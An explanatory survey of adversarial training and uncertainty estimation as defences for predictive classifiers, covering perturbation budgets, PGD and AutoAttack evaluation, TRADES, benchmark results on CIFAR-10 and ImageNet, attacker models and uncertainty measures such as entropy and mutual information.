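# Adversarial training and uncertainty estimation as defences for deployed predictive models

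## The two defences and the attackers they face

Adversarial training and uncertainty estimation are two ways to protect a predictive model from inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Adversarial training changes the model so that it still gives the right answer on such inputs. Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong, so that the surrounding system can withhold that prediction.

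A predictive model learns from examples with known answers and then predicts the answer for new inputs. It may sort scans by diagnosis, mark emails as spam or estimate tomorrow's electricity demand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes predictive models from generative AI and notes that predictive models still dominate industrial use.

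The typical model in this research is a classifier, which outputs a probability for every possible class. Given a photograph, it might output 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for everything else. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. People tend to read that probability as the model's confidence, and the simplest uncertainty estimates start from the model's output probabilities. But ordinary training does not guarantee that the top probability drops on inputs where the model is wrong, and an attacker can exploit this.

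### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers had shown how to get messages past simple spam filters by 2004, before modern neural networks. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method that also worked on neural networks. They computed how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each input value, then changed the values in the direction that worsened the output most.

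In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed why a tiny change can matter, starting with the simplest case, a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n input values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker may move each value by at most ε. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε = 0.031 and an average weight size of 0.01, each value contributes only about 0.0003, but the total moves by nearly 1. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by roughly 0.02.

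Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their one-step attack made one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The second figure is bad news for anyone hoping to catch these errors by looking for low confidence. (There are other explanations of why adversarial examples exist, for instance that models rely on patterns that do predict the label but mean nothing to a human eye.)

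To measure a defence one has to say how much the attacker may change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make under some stated distance. Two distances are common. The maximum-change distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The Euclidean distance, written ℓ₂, adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root:

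√Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ≤ ε

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A maximum-change budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image models, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of ten kinds of object. It also uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for the same images. With that budget, an attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image by only about 2.3 steps each, or change a single value by 127. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, so the two budgets describe attackers of quite different strength.

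Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the budget allows. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the figures for 186 adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the average robust accuracy was 53.4% at the maximum-change budget of 8/255 and 76.4% at the Euclidean budget of 0.5. These averages cover different sets of models, so the gap is not purely an effect of the budget, but a robust accuracy figure means very little without its budget. Even with the budget stated, the measured figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might find errors that the tested attacks missed.

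Croce and colleagues chose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. A cat with 8/255 of noise on it is still a cat. Real attackers are not bound by this limit, and even a wig changes an image by much more than 8/255. During the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, some by people in masks and some with deepfakes or pictures of other people. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that small-distance budgets match real threats poorly. They defend these budgets as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, passing the test does not show that a model will withstand realistic attacks.

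### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Adversarial training tries to keep the model's predictions correct under attack. In its usual form, it generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it on them with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as minimising the worst loss an attacker can cause. Uncertainty estimation tries to withhold wrong predictions rather than correct them. It needs a rejection rule, which withholds a prediction when the uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold and uses a fallback, such as a human reviewer, a second system or a safe stop.

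Uncertainty estimation is closely related to adversarial-example detection, which checks inputs for signs of tampering and rejects those it flags. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists such detectors and robust training as separate defences. Uncertainty estimation is broader than detection because the estimate should be high whenever the prediction is likely to be wrong, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input.

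With a rejection rule, each input has one of four outcomes, because the model's prediction is right or wrong and the system accepts or rejects it. The counts below show the outcomes for 1,000 attacked images in four versions of a system. The counts are hypothetical, but 750 right answers is close to the best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's collection, a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255.

| Defence | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
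|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| Rejection rule only | 40 | 10 | 550 | 400 |
| Adversarial training only | 750 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Both | 650 | 100 | 90 | 160 |

In this example, adversarial training corrects 700 wrong predictions. The rejection rule only moves predictions from accepted to rejected, so the undefended model is still right 50 times and wrong 950 times when the rule is added. Most of the harm comes from wrong answers that the system accepts. Adversarial training reduces these from 950 to 250, and adding the rejection rule reduces them to 90.

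Both defences have drawbacks. In the last row, the system rejects 100 correct answers, and each rejection takes up a reviewer's time or causes an unnecessary stop. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which a table of attacked images doesn't show. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, or 59 more errors per 1,000 images. So if attacks are rare, a defended system can easily make more mistakes in total than an undefended one. Whether the defence is still worthwhile depends on how much worse the errors caused by attacks are.

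### What the attacker can change, know and want

A claim that a defence works is always about a particular attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker by capabilities, knowledge and goals.

In the standard setting, the attacker alters the input to a finished model and stays within the perturbation budget. Other attackers tamper with the training data or the model's parameters, and neither defence, as described here, is built for them. Attackers who alter inputs also differ greatly in how much they control. Someone who uploads a file controls every byte, while someone who puts stickers on a road sign has to cope with distance, angle and light. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates cannot be compared directly when the attackers' abilities or aims differ.

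**What does the attacker know?** Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels, and their scheme fits rejection rules well:

- The attacker knows nothing of the defence and builds adversarial examples against the bare model.
- The attacker knows the design only, meaning what type of defence is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks its parameters and the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the result carries over.
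- The attacker knows everything and can search for an input that fools the model and passes the rejection rule at once.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Papers often call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full access to the model. However, an attacker can have full access to a classifier without knowing that a rejection rule sits behind it, so when a system has both, readers cannot tell from the term "white-box" alone whether the attacker knew about the rule.

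Carlini and colleagues say a defender should assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the system. This follows the principle, held by cryptographers since the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue instead that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers still has value, because attackers pick the easiest method that works and most are poorly informed. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that came from computed adversarial examples.

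Each position seems right for a different decision. A company choosing what to protect first should look at who is actually attacking it. But the informed attacker is the better test of a defence's strength, because protection that depends on secrecy can disappear once the design leaks. Secrecy also protects less than one might expect. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email filter by training a copy of its model and studying the copy.

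An attacker usually wants the system to accept a wrong answer. Any wrong answer will sometimes do, but some attackers need a particular one, such as a malware author who wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. If the system has a rejection rule, an attacker may instead try to cause so many rejections that the system stops being useful. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data suffice for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on every patient makes the hospital order unnecessary tests.

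This attacker wants correct predictions to be rejected (the "right, rejected" column of the table) and does not have to change any predicted labels. Both aims can call for an uncertainty attack, which tries to raise or lower the uncertainty estimate whether or not the label changes. Robust accuracy alone will not reveal the problem, because a system could score perfectly on it and still reject every input.

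### Attacks and natural shifts

Inputs can also change without an attacker, as when snow covers a camera or a hospital buys a new scanner whose images have a different contrast. These natural shifts can make a model much less accurate, but nobody chose them for that purpose. Researchers therefore measure robustness to natural shifts by average accuracy over many kinds of corruption, and robustness to attacks by performance on the worst input the attacker can find.

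The same model can be much less accurate under attack than on naturally corrupted images. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that scores 85.1% on clean images, 76.1% on images with natural corruptions and 54.7% under attack. Training on random noise also gives little protection against deliberate attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise, the attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without noise training.

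Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Bad weather is a much easier test of the rejection rule than an attacker, who does not sample at random and can tune inputs to get past the rule.

In practice, everything unfamiliar to the model goes to one review queue. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector that passes uncertain web pages to human experts. In July 2022 it flagged about 9,000. Most of the phishing pages they studied were unlike anything in the training data, while some used old, simple evasions. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same case but give a total of 4,600, including 100 adversarial examples made by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. This is some evidence that uncertainty can catch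 real evasions, but we can't calculate the catch rate from it, because phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as legitimate never reached the queue.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can be high for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to noise or ambiguity in the data. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "5" that looks just like an "S", where even a reader who has seen a million of each cannot tell which was meant. Epistemic uncertainty is due to what the model has not learned. Their example is a person who knows nothing about mushrooms and is unsure whether one is poisonous, in which case learning about mushrooms would help.

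The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than it looks in these examples. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something extra about an input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For instance, the letters next to the doubtful "5" might show what it is. Epistemic uncertainty, meanwhile, does not always shrink with more data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some of it can remain after any amount of data of the kind the model meets in use, yet vanish after a single observation of another kind. One laboratory test will show whether an untested mushroom is poisonous, even though no number of additional photographs will. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls for replacing the distinction, but it is still a useful rough guide to whether a clearer input or a better-trained model would help.

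A human looking at an adversarially altered picture of a cat still sees a cat, so the picture is not ambiguous. The fault lies in what the model has learned, which suggests that a good epistemic estimate is the natural tool for catching it. But according to Ledda and colleagues, work on uncertainty attacks has relied almost entirely on aleatoric estimates from ordinary single models, with their own earlier study being the exception. There is therefore little evidence on epistemic estimates, which should in principle help most.

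### Beyond image classifiers

Most of the evidence on both defences comes from image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can break published defences, covers only images because so many defences are for images. Images are also convenient to attack, because colour values vary almost continuously and small changes do not alter what the image shows. Text and programs are harder to alter this way, since text is made of discrete words and an altered program must still run. Percentages measured on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, are therefore not a reliable guide to how well a defence would protect a fraud model or a malware scanner.

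Some definitions have to change for regression models, which predict a quantity instead of a class. Almost every numerical prediction is slightly off, so a prediction counts as wrong only when its error exceeds a chosen tolerance. If a model predicts a dose, an attack might count as successful once the error exceeds 5 milligrams. Regression models also have no class probabilities, so uncertainty is more naturally measured by the width of a range around the prediction, with rejection when the range is too wide. The four outcomes are otherwise the same, but their counts now depend on the tolerance as well as the perturbation budget and the rejection threshold.

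In forecasting, the inputs are past measurements, and an attacker who controls one sensor may be able to alter a long run of them, each very slightly. The operator cannot immediately check whether an accepted forecast was wrong, because the true value is only known later. Rejecting a forecast can also cause problems. A grid operator who rejects tomorrow's demand forecast still has to schedule the power stations, and needs a cruder forecast to fall back on.

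## Training the model on adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within the perturbation budget instead, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max objective:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

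Here θ is the model's parameters, x an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change to the input, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no change within the budget can make the model misclassify it. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack that finds a large loss, though not necessarily the largest.

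### One training step

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps and keeps it within the budget. With PGD, one training step on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Add random noise to each image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells how the loss responds to a tiny change in each colour value.
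3. Move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and change the model's weights to lower it.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, where Π is the projection:

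xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

If the budget caps a colour value at 128, the random start might put it at 125. If the loss rises with this value, a step of size 2 takes it to 127, the next takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven such steps.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets close to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better. The results suggest that PGD gets close to the maximum but don't prove it, since a rare point with a much higher loss could still exist.

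The weight update in step 6 also needs justification, because the attacked image depends on the weights. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient computed at the exact maximum gives an update direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because neural networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

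### A worked example

A linear model with three features is small enough to attack and train by hand. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) belongs to the positive class and gets a score of

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30

The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. The worst change lowers the first and third features and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to −0.05, so the model predicts the wrong class.

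Suppose the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, and the learning rate is 0.5. For a positive example, the training update then adds 0.5 × 1/(1 + eˢ) times the input to the weights. At the attacked input (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), it adds 0.256 × (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), or about (0.051, 0.154, 0.077). The table compares this with an ordinary update on the unaltered input.

| | Weights | Score, unaltered | Most the attacker can remove | Score under attack |
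|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.300 | 0.350 | −0.050 |
| After an ordinary update | (2.064, −0.894, 0.585) | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.052 |
| After an adversarial update | (2.051, −0.846, 0.577) | 0.423 | 0.347 | 0.076 |

Either update corrects this input. The fourth column shows that the ordinary update slightly increases the damage a change of 0.1 per feature can do, while the adversarial update reduces it. The adversarial update does so because the attacked input equals the original minus 0.1 times the sign of each weight, so training on it also pulls every weight a little towards zero. The effect is tiny here, but it adds up over thousands of updates.

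For a linear model, the direction that increases the loss most stays the same as the input moves, so a single step finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

### Measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used in the test. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of test images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When the attacker had to build the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the model, accuracy was 64.2%. Researchers therefore needed a strong, standard test.

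Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls.
- The second works the same way but maximises a different loss, based on the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a chosen wrong class. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
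- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and an input counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 68.7% to 36.45%.

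A weak attack that gets stuck makes a model look more robust than it is. A common cause is the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing one model's scores by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged but made the same PGD attack far more effective. In an extreme case, a 2020 model by Pang and colleagues had an accuracy of 89.48% against the first attack in the list and 0.00% against the second.

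Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It does not adapt to the defence it tests, so it can still overestimate the robustness of a model with unusual components.

### Budget, number of steps and loss

The perturbation budget used in training normally equals the one the defender wants to withstand. Mądry and colleagues found that their models did at least as well against smaller budgets, but accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the training budget. This is a reason to train with a generous budget, but larger budgets make the task harder and eventually impossible. An attacker who may change every pixel value by half its full range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

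More attack steps bring training closer to the true worst case, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Ten steps are common for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

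The choice of loss affects how the model balances accuracy on unaltered inputs against robustness. Plain PGD training uses only attacked images. TRADES, an alternative from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from the fact that errors under attack come from two sources:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

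L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities differ between the original and the attacked input. The defender chooses β, and a larger value makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues use 5. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for the defences in an earlier survey. A later evaluation with AutoAttack measured the TRADES model's robust accuracy at 53.08%.

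The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so a defender can apply it to images that nobody has labelled. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with unlabelled images in this way, and takes the labels for the first term from an ordinarily trained model. Other methods keep the two terms but change what they compare. One example is the evidential adversarial training in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, which also aims to improve uncertainty estimates.

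Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the model's weights as well as its input. After making the attacked images, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there, then removes the shift and applies the gradient to the original weights. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and such models tend to do better on attacked images that were not used in training. The method adds roughly one forward and backward pass per batch. The gain can be small, though. One CIFAR-10 model trained this way has a robust accuracy of 60.04%, against 59.53% for an earlier model with the same architecture, and both used additional data.

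### More data and larger models

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust models benefit from far more. Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to produce up to 300 million new ones for their best model, and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another of their models trained on synthetic images alone and still reached 71.7%. Better generators also gave better results for the same amount of computing. This method depends on a generator that produces realistic, correctly labelled examples, which is easier for pictures of cats and lorries than for those of rare diseases.

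Model size matters because a robust model has to separate whole neighbourhoods of inputs, not just single points, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. But the largest model is not always the best use of a given amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model with 79 million parameters on more data and reached 71.59%, using the same amount of computation that an earlier model with 267 million parameters had needed to reach 70.69%. They estimate that training a model of half the most efficient size to the same loss takes only about 10% more computation. For a deployed system this is usually worthwhile, because a smaller model takes less computation to run.

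### Progress since 2017 and the limits of scale

These changes have greatly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are AutoAttack results with a maximum change of 8/255, or a slightly smaller 0.031 for the TRADES model.

| Year | Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A later PGD-trained model (Engstrom and colleagues) | 49.25% |
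| 2019 | TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images added (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.53% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images and a modified architecture (Peng and colleagues) | 71.07% |
| 2024 | More synthetic images, better use of computing (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% |
| 2024 | The previous model plus MeanSparse | 75.28% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to a trained model while keeping its weights frozen. It measures the average of each internal feature channel over the training set, then replaces any value close to that average with the average itself. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit.

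MeanSparse models still led the RobustBench ranking in July 2026, when Bunzel collected its results. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the leader had a robust accuracy of 62.12% at a budget of only 4/255 and classified 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and Hein had measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% for a 2019 model at the same budget. The newest entry in the whole ranking dates from 2024, which may mean either that progress has stalled or, just as plausibly, that researchers have stopped submitting models.

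The last gain in the table, 1.57 points from adding MeanSparse, seems less well established than the underlying model's 73.71%. Amini and colleagues explain that no gradient passes through the MeanSparse operation for values near the average. That was one reason to add it after training, but it can also hinder three of AutoAttack's four attacks, which could make the model look more robust than it is. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients and so gives some protection against an inflated result.

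Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from these quantities. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their own best model took a little over 10²¹. Because the forecast extrapolates across nine powers of ten, it could easily be wrong about the exact amount of computing needed, and it assumes no better training method.

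The ceiling near 90% exists because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong and judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. In some, the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class. The assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact therefore fails for about 7% of the test set. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 7% is a rough figure, because the only judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4. Even so, 100% is the wrong target for changes of this size, since a model that kept the original label on every attacked image would sometimes label images differently from how people see them.

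### The loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs

The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel compared nearly every model in the ranking with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, it was 3.5 points. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Ledda and colleagues found that adversarially trained models also tend to be less confident than they should be.

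Zhang and colleagues give an example in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But every input lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so an attack that can shift inputs by up to ε always makes this classifier wrong. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is more robust.

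This trade-off applies to real data only where inputs of different classes lie very close together, and most pictures of cats and lorries do not. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has also shrunk as methods improved. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2018 averaged 87.14% on such images, compared with 91.42% for those published in 2024. Part of the remaining loss is therefore probably due to limited data and imperfect training rather than a fundamental limit.

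Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can further reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but the system then has to run two models. The best such mixture in Bunzel's collection, MixedNUTS, is 4.27 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary model, the smallest gap of any robust model at that budget.

### Cheaper training and overfitting to the attack

Multi-step attacks take a lot of compute, which makes one-step training attractive. But partway through one-step training, the model can lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the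 training images. During the collapse, accuracy on unaltered images rose and accuracy under a weak three-step attack was 86%, so someone watching only those two numbers would have thought training was going very well.

To find the cause, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. He then moved step by step from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Since the loss hardly changes in this direction, training does nothing to stop the weights drifting along it. The running average drifted much more slowly and stayed robust.

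To counter collapse, Pan tested the model after every epoch on held-out images with ten-step PGD, and reset the weights to their running average when accuracy dropped too far. He combined this with a one-step method that keeps the outputs for original and attacked images close together. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets, but in none with them. With the resets, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below the leaders' 75% but with a small network. On CIFAR-100, it slightly outperformed a multi-step reference method with about half the computation. The resets do not fix the plainest form of one-step training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

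Models can also overfit when the training attack is strong. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. This is called robust overfitting. Stopping early helps, and so does new data. In most of the runs by Bartoldson and colleagues, the model was trained on each synthetic image only once, so it had little chance to memorise it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) changes the objective instead. Its attack searches directly for a misclassification, rather than maximising the usual loss that the training step lowers. This eliminated robust overfitting in its CIFAR-10 experiments.

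### Other distances, larger budgets and patches

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes that the training attack was allowed to make. It may also protect against other changes, but the training objective doesn't include them. Which model is more robust can depend on how the size of a change is measured. Suppose linear model A has weights (2, 0, 0) and linear model B has weights (1, 1, 1). If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1, A's score can fall by 0.20 and B's by 0.30, so A is more robust. If the attacker is instead limited to a total change of 0.15 in Euclidean distance, A's score can fall by 0.30 and B's by only 0.26. Training against the first attacker would push the weights towards A, although B is more robust to the second.

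A leaderboard with one budget cannot reveal such weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from the 8/255 leaderboard and attacked them under three distances: the maximum change, the Euclidean distance and the sum of all changes. For the maximum change, it used five budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, the largest of which is almost ten times the leaderboard's budget. It argues that testing this way exposes worst-case failures that a single distance hides.

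Physical attacks differ even more from the training conditions. Covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image changes only 75 of the 3,072 colour values, or 2.4%, but each can change by up to 255 steps, rather than the 8 allowed in training at 8/255. If the average change is half the full range, the Euclidean distance is at least 4.3, compared with a usual budget of 0.5. With a sticker on a real object, changes in angle and lighting make the images differ even more from those in training.

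The natural response is to train against several attacks at once. The min-max objective allows this because the set of permitted changes can include patches and changes measured by more than one distance. For each input, the training procedure runs every attack and uses the most damaging result or averages the losses. Mądry and colleagues describe training against multiple attackers as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximum. The computation spent on attacks grows with their number, so three ten-step attacks need thirty steps per batch. The model may also do worse against each attack than one trained for that attack alone because, as with models A and B, the best weights for one distance are not the best for another. Training still has to include the attacks the model will face. For example, a defender who expects stickers on road signs has to include stickers in both training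 and testing.

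## Estimating uncertainty and deciding when to reject

Uncertainty estimation, unlike adversarial training, doesn't need a list of expected attacks. Methods for estimating uncertainty differ in how much computation they need and which mistakes they catch.

### Estimates from a single output

The simplest uncertainty estimate is one minus the highest class probability. An output of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) gives 0.10. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities:

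H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly, reaching 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. With two classes, both estimates rank inputs in the same order. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest probability, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

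Both estimates require almost no extra computation, because the classifier computes the probabilities anyway. But they mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An output of (0.5, 0.5) may mean that the input is ambiguous, or that it is unlike anything in the training data.

### Disagreement between models

Comparing several models helps to separate the two. Suppose M models give the outputs p₁ to p_M for the same input, with average p̄. The entropy of p̄ measures the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual outputs leaves the mutual information, an estimate of the epistemic part:

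MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

Mutual information is high when each model is fairly certain but the models contradict each other. An example with two models and two classes shows the difference:

| Outputs of the two models | Predictive entropy | Average of their entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

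The average output is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so predictive entropy does not distinguish them. Knowing the true label would show which model to trust in the top row, but would favour neither model in the bottom row.

Some studies instead use the variance of the class probabilities across models. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) shows that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series for the mutual information. In the top row, the two classes' variances add up to 0.32, close to the mutual information of 0.368.

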